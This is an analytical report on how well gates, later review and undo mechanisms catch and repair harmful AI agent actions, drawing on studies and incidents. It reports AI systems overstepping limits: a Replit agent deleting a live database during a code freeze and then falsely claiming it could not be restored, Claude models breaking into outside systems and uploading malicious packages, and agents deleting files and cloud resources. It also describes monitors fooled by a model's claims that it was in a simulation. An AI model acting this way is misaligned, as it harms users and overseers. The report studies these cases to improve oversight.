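Yang and colleagues' findings suggest why tool results made Anthropic's reviewer worse at judging overeager actions. Adding tool results cut the miss rate from 9% to 2% when the rules were clear, but left the overall rate about the same when nobody had stated them (62%, compared with 58% without tool results). A tool result can show that a file belongs to someone else, but this helps only if the reviewer knows that ownership matters. Anthropic leaves tool results out mainly because an attacker could plant instructions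 in them, which Yang and colleagues didn't test.

Codex's reviewer made a different kind of error, approving some actions that it had itself rated as poorly authorized. It rates both how clearly the user authorized an action and how risky the action is. In one round with the rules stated, it rated 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions as poorly authorized. It blocked all 46 of those that it considered high-risk, but approved 16 of the 30 it considered medium-risk, usually because it judged the action reversible or small. That may be acceptable to a company that wants to gate only serious actions, but it may not satisfy a user who has said "only my files".

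Test results thus depend heavily on how many of the harmful actions are harmful because of something the user never said. A reviewer that misses 10% of harmful actions when the rules are clear and 80% when they aren't would have an overall miss rate of 10% + 70% × s, where s is the share of harmful actions for which the rules are unclear. That rate is 17% when s is one in ten and 73% when s is nine in ten. The same reviewer could therefore score close to either Anthropic's figure or Ji and colleagues'. None of these studies measured s in ordinary use.

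### AI-written notes that wait for raters

The largest public record of a gate on what AI systems post comes from Community Notes, X's system for adding context to misleading posts. Contributors propose notes, and X shows a note to everyone only after people who usually disagree have rated it helpful. Since September 2025, AI systems have also been able to propose notes through an official channel, under the same rule. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of all visible notes, according to the news outlet Indicator.

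The raters do stop errors. *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025), an article in the Columbia Journalism Review, describes how they kept one AI-written note from appearing. The note, about an incident in September 2025, asserted that Donald Trump's presidency had ended in January 2021. Raters also never approved an AI note that wrongly dated television footage of a Boston protest to 2017. But they could see the draft, and the false claim reached the public through them as screenshots spread. Senator Ted Cruz based a post on the draft, but the post has since disappeared.

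*AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study by the Washington think tank R Street, covers 31,464 AI notes from September 2025 to March 2026. X showed 18.0% of the AI notes and 8.9% of human notes. Raters rejected 2.3% of the AI notes and 4.1% of human notes.

Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, found the opposite order when they ran their own AI writer for three months. X showed 13% of its 1,614 notes, compared with 18% of the human notes on the same posts. At the time, an AI writer could work on a post only after enough users had flagged it, so its notes usually arrived later and received fewer ratings (a median of 22, compared with 51 for human notes). Individual raters liked the AI notes better. The complaint most specific to AI notes was that a note wasn't needed, often because the AI had corrected a joke.

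Both studies show that the gate rejects few notes outright, while far more never get a verdict. In R Street's data, 71.5% of AI notes and 79.5% of human notes were still waiting for more ratings.

Some of those notes are waiting for good reason, because their support comes mainly from one political side and the gate is meant to hold back such notes. But about 7,000 of the AI notes had not attracted enough raters. R Street estimates that about 6,200 of these would have passed with enough ratings, which would have doubled the number of AI notes on display. The estimate assumes that these notes are as good as the same writers' other notes. That may be generous, since notes on obscure or uninteresting posts probably attract fewer raters.

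Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, explains how the scoring produces this backlog. Let r be a note's average rating, adjusted for how generous its raters usually are and for their political leanings, and let k be the number of ratings. The score is then approximately

r × k / (k + 9)

and a note needs at least 0.40, along with some other conditions. A note with an r of 0.8 reaches the threshold with 9 ratings, but a note with an r of 0.5 needs 36. The extra 9 in the formula works like nine imaginary raters who found the note useless. It stops a handful of friends from pushing a bad note through, but it also holds back good notes that few people see.

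Laprevotte examined 529,847 notes, written by people and AI systems, that had met all the main conditions except the score. About a third would eventually pass if they kept receiving ratings like the ones they already had, but most won't get them. Among the older notes in this group, 44% received no further ratings after the first day.

The study also tests a looser rule, which publishes a note if its support is stronger than that of several notes X has already accepted. Of 857,256 notes, the rule would have published 35,945 that X held back. A representative sample of raters judged these about as helpful as the notes that only X's rule let through. So X could apparently have published thousands more notes without lowering their quality as raters judge it.

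X has dealt with the shortage of raters mainly by limiting the notes that reach them. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who help run the system, describe its controls on AI writers in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. A new writer must first pass automated checks for working links, abusive language and opinion on 50 trial notes. After that, its daily limit depends on its record. A writer whose accepted notes exceed its rejected ones by 10% of its recent output may submit 50 notes a day, and at 20% the limit is 500.

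X's own AI writer goes further, using several models to discard weak drafts before submission. It also deletes a note after as few as three ratings if another model predicts the note will fail. In June 2026, it wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those X showed, while taking up only 22% of the raters' work.

This kind of filtering raises the share of good notes among those raters see, so raters waste less effort. It can't help with errors that raters tend to make. The writer and its filters learn from what raters have found helpful, so a false note that appeals to raters will probably get past the models too, much as 110 dangerous commands got past both Anthropic's reviewer and its testers.

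None of these studies measures how many false AI notes the raters approve. The "helpful" label is based on the raters' own judgments, so a high share of helpful notes doesn't show how often this gate lets false ones through. Miller and colleagues cite an earlier study that found 97% of notes about COVID-19 and vaccines entirely accurate, but that was before AI systems could submit notes through the official channel.

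### Measuring misses in real use

A conclusive estimate of the miss rate would require a random sample of real actions, labeled by people who have no stake in the result and don't know what the gate decided. The sample would have to include actions that skip the reviewer, such as edits to project files. The labelers would also need to know what the user wanted, which would sometimes mean asking the user, because so much of it goes unsaid.

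No such measurement exists for coding agents, partly because harm is rare. If one action in 1,000 is harmful and the gate misses 17% of those, only about one in 6,000 of the actions it allows is a miss. Finding 100 misses would mean labeling nearly 600,000 allowed actions. A model could screen these actions and send suspicious ones to people, but people would still have to check a random sample of the rest to account for harmful actions the model overlooked.

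Lim and Neo point out that outside researchers also lack access to agents' real traffic, which the companies running them keep closed, and that models increasingly detect invented tests and behave differently in them. To work around this, they take real coding sessions from a public collection, cut them off partway, and have another model play the user from there. A judge couldn't reliably tell the results from real sessions.

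The share of sessions in which an agent overstepped ranged from 1% to 94%, depending mostly on the situation the researchers set up. Researchers can therefore use realistic tests to learn what agents do in a given situation, but they need real traffic to learn how often that situation comes up. Anthropic already uses sessions from users who have agreed to share their data, so an outside group could start with those sessions if the users also agreed to let it see them.

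## How late and how often harm is caught afterwards

When a harmful action passes a check or is never checked, the damage depends on how soon someone finds it. The best measurements come from social media, where researchers can compare how long a post stays up with how quickly people respond to it. *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation* (Goldstein, Edelson and colleagues, 2023) covers about 2 million posts that US news sources published on Facebook between mid-December 2020 and mid-January 2021.

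Posts received 90% of their engagement (likes and other reactions, shares and comments) within 30 hours. In the first three weeks, before the January 6 attack on the US Capitol, 3,843 of the posts disappeared after a median of 21 hours on the site. Goldstein and colleagues estimate that removal prevented only 21% of the engagement these posts would otherwise have received.

### Why 21 hours is late

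A simple curve gives almost the same result. Suppose engagement comes fastest at the start and then tails off exponentially, so that after t hours the share still to come is

e^(−t/τ)

The constant τ reflects how long posts stay active. Since 10% of the engagement is still to come after 30 hours, τ is 30 / ln 10, or about 13 hours. Removing a post after 21 hours can therefore prevent at most e^(−21/13), or about 20%, of its engagement.

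The match is partly luck, because the real posts disappeared at many different times and a few popular ones dominate the total. But the curve gives a rough idea of how much faster removal would help. Half of a post's engagement comes in its first nine hours. Removing a post after 10.5 hours instead of 21 would prevent about 45% of its total engagement, and removing it after one hour would prevent 93%.

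Slowing the spread of posts would help as much as removing them sooner. If posts took 60 hours instead of 30 to get 90% of their engagement, removing them after 21 hours would also prevent about 45% of engagement. Goldstein and colleagues recommend research on this approach.

A few posts in the study did much of the damage. Only 61 of the 3,843 were viral, meaning they had at least 14,600 engagements, but those 61 received 45% of all engagement. They also stayed up longer, for a median of 24 hours. In the hour before the typical removal time, viral posts gained an average of 1,583 engagements, compared with 7.5 for other posts. Moderators who check the fastest-growing posts first will therefore prevent far more harm than those who work through complaints in order.

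The 21% is an estimate, because nobody can observe the engagement that a removed post would have had. Goldstein and colleagues based it on how engagement with other posts from the same page grew. When they tested the method on about 10,000 posts that had stayed up, the predicted total engagement was within 5% of the real total.

A bigger problem is that they checked only once a day whether each post was still up. A post could have stayed up for almost a day after they last saw it, so removal probably prevented less than 21%. But the study could miss posts that Facebook deleted within a few hours, and it couldn't include any that Facebook blocked before publication, so Facebook's moderation as a whole may have worked better than this figure suggests. Some publishers may have deleted their own posts, though Goldstein and colleagues think Facebook removed the vast majority.

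The figure also leaves out harmful posts that nobody removed. If moderators find a share q of the harmful posts and remove each one after t hours, the share of all harmful engagement that they prevent is

q × e^(−t/τ)

Moderators who find half of the harmful posts after 21 hours prevent only about 10% of the engagement. Finding every harmful post after 21 hours prevents less engagement than finding a quarter of them within one hour.

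On January 12, 2021, Facebook apparently began removing older posts connected with the Capitol attack. For posts removed from that day on that had been up for more than 30 hours, removal prevented just 0.6% of their expected engagement. Late removal may still be worthwhile when the harm doesn't depend on the size of the audience. For example, removing a post that gives someone's home address can protect that person even after most readers have seen it.

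### Takedowns on five platforms

The Facebook study covers one month and one kind of publisher. *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (Truong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) covers takedowns on five platforms over all of 2024, using records in which the platform had classified the content as illegal. The records come from a public database in which the European Union's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to record their moderation decisions, with the dates of the post and the decision.

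Researchers estimated that the average time from publication to takedown was 6 days on TikTok, 31 on Facebook, 87 on Instagram, 136 on Snapchat and 286 on YouTube. They consider these estimates optimistic, because the curve they fitted gives too little weight to the longest delays.

The differences between platforms partly reflect what each one removes. About 92% of YouTube's cases were copyright violations, which took an average of 276 days. The averages for hate speech were much closer, at 12 days on YouTube and 10 on TikTok. A long average can also be a sign of diligence, because a platform that starts finding violations in old videos will report longer delays than one that doesn't check them.

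To find out how much these delays matter, Truong and colleagues simulated a social network:

1. The network has about 10,000 accounts, connected in a pattern taken from real Twitter followers.
2. At each step, an account can post a new message, reshare one from its feed or do nothing. Accounts prefer to reshare messages that are appealing, recent and popular.
3. About 1% of new messages are illegal.
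4. At each step, every illegal message has the same chance of removal. The researchers set this chance so that messages last, on average, as long as the delay they want to test. A removed message vanishes from every feed.
5. The researchers compare the result with the same network when nobody removes anything.

When the average delay was under nine hours, removal cut the spread of illegal content by about 95% or more. With an average delay of one day, removal cut the number of people who saw it by only about 60%. Once the average delay reached about 46 days, removal had almost no effect on how much illegal content was circulating, and Instagram, Snapchat and YouTube all had longer average delays than that.

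These results are more favorable to removal than the Facebook study, where removal after a median of 21 hours prevented only 21% of engagement. One reason is that removal times vary in the simulation. When the average is one day, many messages are removed within a few hours, before most people have seen them. Applying the same variation to the Facebook curve raises the share of engagement prevented from 16% to 35%. The rest of the gap is probably because resharing in the simulation can keep messages spreading for longer.

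The Facebook study is better evidence of how quickly posts reach their audience because it measured real engagement. On its curve, removing posts after an average of 31 days would prevent less than 2% of their engagement. The 46-day limit is therefore probably generous, at least for news posts.

The audit's sample is also unusual. In *Automated Transparency*, Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues (2024) examined 131 million decisions in the same database from November 2023. They found that platforms had labeled only 0.2% of them as concerning illegal content and had cited their own terms of service for the rest. The audit therefore doesn't show how long most rule-breaking posts stay up.

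### Legal deadlines

Some governments have tried to shorten these delays by law. Truong and colleagues describe laws in Germany, Austria and France that give platforms 24 hours to act on obviously illegal content and seven days for other illegal content. France's Constitutional Council struck down the French law, partly because platforms would have had to decide what was illegal before a judge could rule. The Digital Services Act sets no fixed deadline but requires platforms to act "expeditiously".

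Fixed deadlines remain in the US and India. The US TAKE IT DOWN Act, passed in 2025, gives platforms 48 hours from a valid request by the person shown to remove an intimate image published without consent, including one made with AI. India amended its rules in February 2026 to give platforms three hours to obey a court or government order.

The following table uses the Facebook curve to show how much engagement a platform would prevent if it used all the time allowed. That amount depends on how soon the complaint or order arrives.

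| Time allowed | Complaint or order arrives at once | It arrives six hours after publication |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours (India) | 79% | 50% |
| 24 hours (the German and Austrian laws, obvious cases) | 16% | 10% |
| 48 hours (United States, intimate images) | 2.5% | 1.6% |
| 7 days (the German and Austrian laws, other cases) | Almost none | Almost none |

The curve comes from news posts, so it probably understates the value of the US law, because an intimate image can hurt the person in it whenever somebody finds it, perhaps years later.

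A deadline for acting on complaints also does not shorten the time before anyone complains. Most platforms report that they already typically act within 24 hours of a complaint. Truong and colleagues infer that much of the delay they measured came before anyone had detected or flagged the content. If a post goes unnoticed for a month, cutting the deadline from 24 hours to three makes almost no difference to how long it stays up.

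Short deadlines can also lead to more false takedowns, because moderators have less time to check whether a post is illegal. Truong and colleagues suggest that platforms immediately remove only the obvious cases and show doubtful posts to fewer people while they investigate. This would slow the spread of harmful posts and do less damage to harmless ones than removing them.

### How long AI systems' mistakes lasted

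Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025 drew complaints quickly because anyone on X could see them, but xAI didn't pause Grok until 16 hours after the faulty update.

A post from the first hour could have been up for most of that time, while one written just before the pause had hardly any readers yet. If Grok had posted harmful replies at a steady rate and xAI had deleted them all at the moment of the pause, the Facebook curve implies that they would already have received about 42% of the engagement they would have had if left up. The true share was probably higher, since xAI was still deleting posts that evening and people may engage with posts sooner on X than on Facebook.

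Members of Congress said Grok repeated one trope more than 100 times in an hour. If it had kept up that rate for 16 hours, it would have published more than 1,600 such posts. But the repetition makes the posts easier to find, because one complaint can reveal the pattern and the operator can then search for the rest.

Mistakes that the public can't see may last much longer. On the night of July 18, 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page. The model made this up while carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It had been told not to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but its instructions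 didn't rule out submitting forms.

Anthropic discovered the false tip on September 28, 72 days after Claude submitted it, and told the police nine days later, on October 7. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026) reports that the police had not known about the tip until then because it was marked as spam in the website's records and nobody had forwarded it to them.

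The tip therefore did little harm, but not because of Anthropic's review. A detective who received the tip might have spent days looking for a witness who didn't exist. The Facebook curve doesn't fit this kind of action, because the harm starts only when someone relies on the false information. To prevent that harm, a correction would have had to come before a detective acted on the tip, whether that happened after two hours or two weeks.

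Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this case among several kinds of unintended action, some of them on government websites. Anthropic judges that the cases identified so far had minimal impact.

More serious incidents also went unnoticed for months. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations during security tests in which they had internet access by mistake. The earliest incidents dated from April, but Anthropic didn't start looking until July 23, after OpenAI had disclosed a similar incident. It identified all three the next day and notified the organizations on July 27. Neither of the two it reached had noticed anything.

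In one of these incidents, a model uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, a public collection of Python software. PyPI's security systems removed it automatically after about an hour, much faster than the takedowns on social media. By then, 15 real systems had downloaded and run the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's systems. Removing the package didn't undo that access, so the damage could continue.

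| Case | Time until discovery | Who discovered it |
|---|---|---|
| Grok's posts, July 2025 | Less than a day | Users of X and the Anti-Defamation League |
| False police tip, July 2026 | 72 days | Anthropic |
| Earliest of the three break-ins, April 2026 | About three months | Anthropic |
| A fourth break-in, January 2026 | About seven months | Anthropic |

These cases suggest that public mistakes spread and get noticed quickly, while private ones can go unnoticed until the operator searches its own records. The 53 user images that OpenAI's agents posted through unlisted links also fit this pattern, since few people would have come across them. But companies chose to disclose most of these cases, and the list can't include any that nobody has found. The break-ins happened in tests without the safeguards Anthropic uses in its released products, so they don't show how long such an incident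 would last in ordinary use.

Later review can take minutes or days instead of months. OpenAI's monitor reviews its employees' coding sessions within 30 minutes of their end. Most of the delay in finding break-ins by Anthropic's models came before the company began searching its existing records of what the models had done. Once it began, it found the first three within two days.

### What later searches miss

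A search can also miss incidents. Anthropic found the fourth break-in only in August because its first search, of about 141,000 test records, had left out a set of tests that also had internet access. Anthropic discovered the gap while collecting records for METR, which evaluates AI models and had agreed to investigate the incidents independently.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records. An initial scan selected 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but no others as serious.

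The wider search is more reassuring than the first because it covered over 3,000 times as many records. But four known incidents are too few to measure how much it misses. A search that missed half of all such incidents would still find all four about one time in 16. Anthropic also knew about the four before it ran the search, so they may have been easier to find than an incident of an unfamiliar kind.

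A reviewer can have the right record and still misjudge it. Anthropic tested newer monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact. The monitors detected two of the first three incidents but would have missed the one with the malicious package, because they accepted the model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation. Claude Code's automated reviewer, which doesn't see the agent's reasoning, would also have blocked two of the three.

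This result complicates the case for giving a later reviewer as much information as possible. An agent's private reasoning can reveal a hidden plan, but it can also mislead the reviewer, just as its comments can mislead a gate. To reduce this risk, one reviewer could read the whole record and another only the actions and their results, with an investigation whenever they disagree.

Anthropic has responded to these incidents partly by adding checks before actions take effect. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a model that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations after the false police tip and similar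 cases came to light. Cutting off access would have prevented the tip, but it makes the tests less realistic for agents that will later work on the live web.

### Measuring detection and delay

To judge how well later correction works for AI agents, outsiders would need to know what share of harmful actions companies find, and how soon. Companies have published individual cases and counts of alerts, but outsiders can't tell from these how much harm went unnoticed.

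One way to estimate the number of missed cases is to compare two separate searches, a method biologists use to count animals. Suppose a monitor finds 80 harmful actions and users report 25, 20 of which the monitor also found. The monitor then found 80% of the cases users reported. If it found the same share of all harmful actions, there were about 100 in total, and the monitor and users both missed 15.

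The estimate is reliable only if the two searches are independent. If the monitor and the users both catch mainly the obvious cases, the true total is higher than the estimate. For example, OpenAI's monitor flagged every incident that employees had reported, so this method would estimate that it missed none.

A company could also plant harmless imitations of harmful actions among its agents' real work, without telling the reviewers, and record how many the reviewers find and how long it takes them. However, the imitations may be easier to recognize than real harmful actions.

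Each published case should include at least four dates: when the agent acted, when someone detected the harm, when the company told the people affected, and when someone corrected it. Truong and colleagues make a similar request of social media platforms, whose public records lack the date of detection. The Philadelphia police gave the first three dates in their statement, so readers can tell that detection took 72 of the 81 days before the police heard about the tip.

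Companies would also have to avoid reporting only the average delay for the cases they find. Suppose agents take 100 harmful actions in three months, and the company finds 60 of them after one day, 10 after 30 days, and the other 30 never. The average delay for the cases it found is about five days, but that figure leaves out the 30 it missed. The company would give a fuller picture by reporting that it found 60% of the harmful actions within a day and 70% within a month. It could estimate the total using a random sample or planted cases.

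With figures like these, an operator could compare later correction with a gate. If a bot's posts spread as quickly as those in the Facebook study, a gate that misses 17% of harmful posts, the rate Anthropic published for coding actions, would prevent about 83% of the harmful engagement. To match that without a gate, moderators would have to find 90% of the harmful posts and remove each one within an hour. If they took three hours, removing every harmful post would prevent only 79%.

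## Which actions can be undone

Finding a harmful action quickly helps only if someone can still repair the damage. A saved copy is sometimes enough, but some repairs also require access rights. Patil and colleagues point out that software with full control of a file system or database can undo changes to it, while software connected to a Gmail account can do only what Google allows. Other repairs depend on a bank, a cloud provider or the person who received a message, and some effects cannot be reversed at all.

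| Action | What reversal needs | What remains after a good repair |
|---|---|---|
| Edit to a file under version control | The saved version | Anything that someone already did with the bad version |
| Change to a database | A backup or change history, and the right to restore it | The loss of good changes made since the backup |
| Deletion of a cloud resource | A copy, which only the provider may be able to reach | Hours or days without the service |
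| Payment | The recipient, or a bank or shop that can return the money | Fees and delay |
| Email | Nothing works once a stranger has read it | What the recipient knows |
| Public post | The right to delete it, and the help of everyone who copied it | Copies and readers' memories |
| Leaked password or key | The right to replace it | Whatever someone did with it first |
| Leaked personal fact | Nobody can supply it | The disclosure |

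### Files and their saved versions

Version control protects only files that someone has added to it. In November 2026, the law professor William Baude asked Claude to renumber pages, and it deleted his fall syllabus and a year of lecture notes. Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, reports that Baude recovered them only because Dropbox kept earlier versions where Claude couldn't reach them.

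A copy that the agent can access gives much weaker protection. Cross also describes a September incident in which Claude Code deleted about 48,000 real project files in 103 seconds, although its instructions allowed it to change only a test copy. It misjudged where the copy ended because of a Windows feature that links one folder to another.

Even with version control, an undo command may restore less than the user expects. Chen and colleagues scripted five tasks in which an agent makes a mistake, then undid the bad step and checked whether the task could continue. They compared their own system, Cordon, with standard Git commands over 15 trials each.

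| Method | Median time to undo | Median differences left in the files | Task could continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cordon | 4 ms | 0 | 15 of 15 |
| Git restore | 11 ms | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset | 12 ms | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset, then clean | 22 ms | 0 | 12 of 15 |

The first two Git commands restored the files Git was tracking but left behind new ones the agent had created. Adding the clean command removed those, but recovery still failed in the task where the agent had changed a file's permissions, because Git doesn't fully record permissions. Waghmare and Sufi found another exception involving Git merges, which combine two lines of work. In their tests, recovery also depended on how the person tried to undo the mistake.

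Cordon's perfect score comes from five failures that its designers chose. All five involved local files, and nobody had to notice the mistake before it was undone. In a separate set of 45 risky tasks, Cordon's bookkeeping and checks took 22–23% of the running time, not counting waits for approval. Cordon didn't make agents worse at ordinary work. They completed 90% of tasks on one standard benchmark with it and 87.5% without it, and all the tasks on another either way.

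### The Replit database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with Replit's AI agent. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes his enthusiastic early posts. After about a week of daily work, he ordered a code freeze, meaning the agent should change nothing without his permission.

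The agent then deleted the live database. It held 1,206 records on executives and about 1,200 on companies, according to SaaStr. Fortune (2025) reports that when Lemkin questioned the agent, it admitted running unauthorized commands and said it had panicked at empty query results. SaaStr's explanation is more useful for designing such systems. The agent had direct access to the live database during development, so its mistakes were not confined to a separate copy.

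The agent also told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that Replit's rollback feature didn't cover databases. Both statements were false. On July 19, Lemkin posted that the rollback had worked.

He could have found the right answer in Replit's instructions. The Stack points out that the quick-start guide described a rollback as reversing database changes along with everything else. Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* also lists connected databases among the things a checkpoint saves.

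Neon, which supplies databases for Replit apps, typically keeps their change history for up to seven days. If a user with that protection had believed the agent's false statement that the data couldn't be restored and come back two weeks later, the history might have expired, leaving no way to restore the data.

Fortune reports that Lemkin recovered the data manually, while *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a blog post that reproduces Fast Company's interview with Replit's chief executive, credits Replit. Either way, a Replit rollback discards every change made since the chosen checkpoint, including good ones.

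Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones, improve its rollback systems and add a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. Lemkin concluded that he should have challenged the agent's account of the damage.

A similar incident suggests why an agent may be a poor judge of its own repairs. In *Remediation*, Vanlightly describes a user who asked Google's Gemini CLI, a command-line agent, to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent treated it as successful. It then destroyed the files by moving each one to the folder that didn't exist. When asked to undo this, it searched for the files in that same missing folder. Vanlightly recommends recovery systems that don't depend on the agent, because the mistake that caused the damage also made the repair fail.

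### When only the provider can help

In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, Alexey Grigorev, who runs online data courses, describes a deletion in February 2026 that took a day and some outside help to reverse. He was using Claude Code with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources. Terraform lists everything it manages in a state file, which Grigorev had left on an old computer. Without that file, Terraform had no record of the existing resources and began creating duplicates.

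Grigorev noticed and told the agent to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied the old state file across. The agent unpacked it and replaced the current one with it, so Terraform's list now included the live course platform. The agent then said it would be cleaner to have Terraform destroy everything on its list. Grigorev thought this sounded reasonable and didn't stop the agent.

The command deleted the database, the servers and the automatic backups. Grigorev upgraded his support plan, which raised his cloud bill by about 10%, and Amazon's staff found a snapshot that he couldn't see in his own account. They restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One table held 1,943,200 rows. Fortune (2026) also reports that Amazon helped him recover the data.

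A customer in Grigorev's position couldn't have known beforehand whether the deletion could be undone. Grigorev had assumed the backups would remain after the database was deleted. They didn't, but a copy existed that he had no way of knowing about.

Two customers of Railway, another cloud company, faced the same uncertainty in April 2026. A person who deleted a storage volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion through its programming interface took effect immediately. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum, an employee told a customer who had deleted a volume through the programming interface that the data was permanently gone.

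Later that month, a coding agent working for PocketOS, which makes software for rental businesses, found an access token on a user's computer and used it to delete the company's live database in the same way. PocketOS initially understood from Railway that the data could not be recovered, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*, but Railway restored it. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026).

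Abdelwahab gives Railway's explanation in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The company keeps disaster backups at another site, whether or not the customer has set up any, but the deletion had made the customer's backups look unavailable. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to its API and to the backups themselves. The same command is now much easier to reverse, even if the agent issuing it is no more careful.

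Some actions may be impossible to undo. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a production server and reportedly wiped a finished season, erasing months of work.

### Payments, orders and emails

Reversing a payment usually means making a second one. A shop can refund a card purchase, perhaps minus a fee. Money sent to the wrong bank account is harder to get back, because the recipient may refuse to return it or may already have spent it. With most cryptocurrencies, no institution can reverse a confirmed transfer, so the sender depends on the recipient to return the money.

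Software can automate refunds and cancellations, but it needs an accurate record of what has already happened. Suppose an agent orders a refund, and the connection fails before the shop's system confirms it. The customer may get the money twice if the agent tries again, but if it gives up, it may record that no refund took place when one did.

Mohammadi and colleagues tested Atomix, their transaction system, with an agent that handled simulated customer-service tasks for a shop, and made some of the agent's tool calls fail. A task counted as a clean success only if it left no duplicates, leftovers or unfinished repairs. At a fault rate of 30%, Atomix achieved this in 57% of tasks, compared with 0% to 7% for six alternatives. Its advantage was greatest when a tool completed its action but failed before returning a result.

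The test used only 30 tasks at each fault rate, so the 57% is a rough estimate, and real services fail far less often. Still, even with the best system, about 13 of the 30 tasks didn't end cleanly, in a simulated shop where no one had to agree to a cancellation.

Whether a sent email can be undone depends mostly on who has access to the recipient's mailbox. Inside one company, an administrator can often delete a message from every mailbox before anyone opens it. If the message goes to a stranger outside the company, the administrator can't delete it once it is sent. An agent that picks the wrong contact from an address book can therefore make a trivial or a permanent mistake, depending on whether that contact works at the company.

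### When the correction does the damage

A correction can itself be a mistake. *Always-On Agents* warns that restoring an agent to an earlier checkpoint can duplicate an effect that has already happened, or revive a permission that was supposed to lapse. For example, an agent that pays an invoice and then returns to a checkpoint from before the payment may pay it again. Cordon avoids this by keeping a record of outgoing actions that survives a crash, and it resends an action only if there is evidence that the first attempt didn't go through.

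An agent may also undo work that was correct. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tests how agents respond when someone falsely blames their work for a problem. Each of its 365 tasks starts from work known to be correct, which the agent has either just completed and checked or inherited with a record of the reasons behind it. A message or project file then blames the work for a failure, without specifying a remedy. The facts that would show whether the work caused the failure are on a system the agent can't reach, so the agent should leave the work alone and ask for evidence.

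In one task, an infrastructure leader blames a website's security certificate for a mismatch. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol recognized that the certificate had no replacement and that removing it would disable secure connections to the site, but removed it anyway. To measure the harm, the researchers replayed 60 secure connections, which all succeed with the certificate and fail without it.

Mao and colleagues ran 14 models in Claude Code. The agents damaged correct work in 12.5% of runs with Claude Sonnet 5, the lowest rate, and 60.1% with MiniMax-M2.7, the highest. Weaker models mostly accepted the blame and then acted on it. Stronger models did less damage, but when they did damage the work, they had often already found the evidence that supported it. Claude Opus 5 damaged the work in 19.7% of its runs, and in more than half of those it had already cited that evidence.

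The researchers then tried three interventions on GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3, running each model in four agent programs:

- **Evidence rule:** the agent's instructions require new evidence, which someone can check independently, before it reverses verified work.
- **Gate on irreversible actions:** software holds a destructive action until the agent cites such evidence or the user confirms a second time.
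- **Live-signal gate:** the same gate operates only when the recent record suggests that the agent has accepted false blame or overlooked evidence.

| Intervention | Runs with damage | Average share of replayed events that failed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9% | 34.4% |
| Evidence rule | 13.2% | 11.4% |
| Gate on irreversible actions | 11.9% | 9.6% |
| Live-signal gate | 10.8% | 8.9% |

The interventions cut the share of runs with damage by 69%, 72% and 74%. The evidence rule did nearly as well as the gates, although it is only a written instruction.

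However, every accusation in the test was false, so an agent that refused all corrections would have scored perfectly. The results don't show how often the same interventions would delay a repair that was needed. Anyone who relies on correcting agents afterwards also needs to know this, because most complaints about an agent's work may well be justified. Mao and colleagues note that their design could also test agents on true accusations.

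### Public posts that other people have copied

Deleting a post usually also removes reposts made with the platform's own button, because they point to the original, but it leaves screenshots and pasted quotations in place. The simulation by Truong and colleagues assumed that all copies disappear with the original, so its results overstate how well takedowns work wherever people share posts as screenshots or pasted quotations.

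Several incidents in this section show that copies of a post can outlast the original. The user who lost files to Gemini CLI has since deleted the post about it, but Vanlightly's article still quotes it. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* is a copy of the PocketOS founder's post, hosted on an unrelated text-sharing site. If Lemkin deleted all his posts about Replit, The Register's article would still quote him, and if The Register removed that, the AI Incident Database would still have the full text. The people who copied these posts did so because they found them interesting, not to defeat a takedown, and people are likely to copy a bot's most embarrassing mistakes for the same reason.

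These examples show that copies can outlast a deletion, but not how often they do. Researchers cannot easily count the copies, because many are in private messages or on people's phones.

How much a surviving copy matters depends on the type of harm. Suppose ten people have copied a post, and the operator has an independent 90% chance of getting each copy removed. On average, nine copies are removed, which prevents most of the remaining harm if that harm depends on how many people read the post. But the chance that all ten are removed is 0.9^10, or about 35%. If the post contains someone's home address, one remaining copy may be enough to let a person find and harm them.

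The owner of a leaked password can make every copy worthless by replacing the password, without finding any of them. This doesn't reverse what an intruder did before the change, as the malicious package that Claude uploaded to PyPI showed. A leaked medical diagnosis or trade secret has no equivalent remedy.

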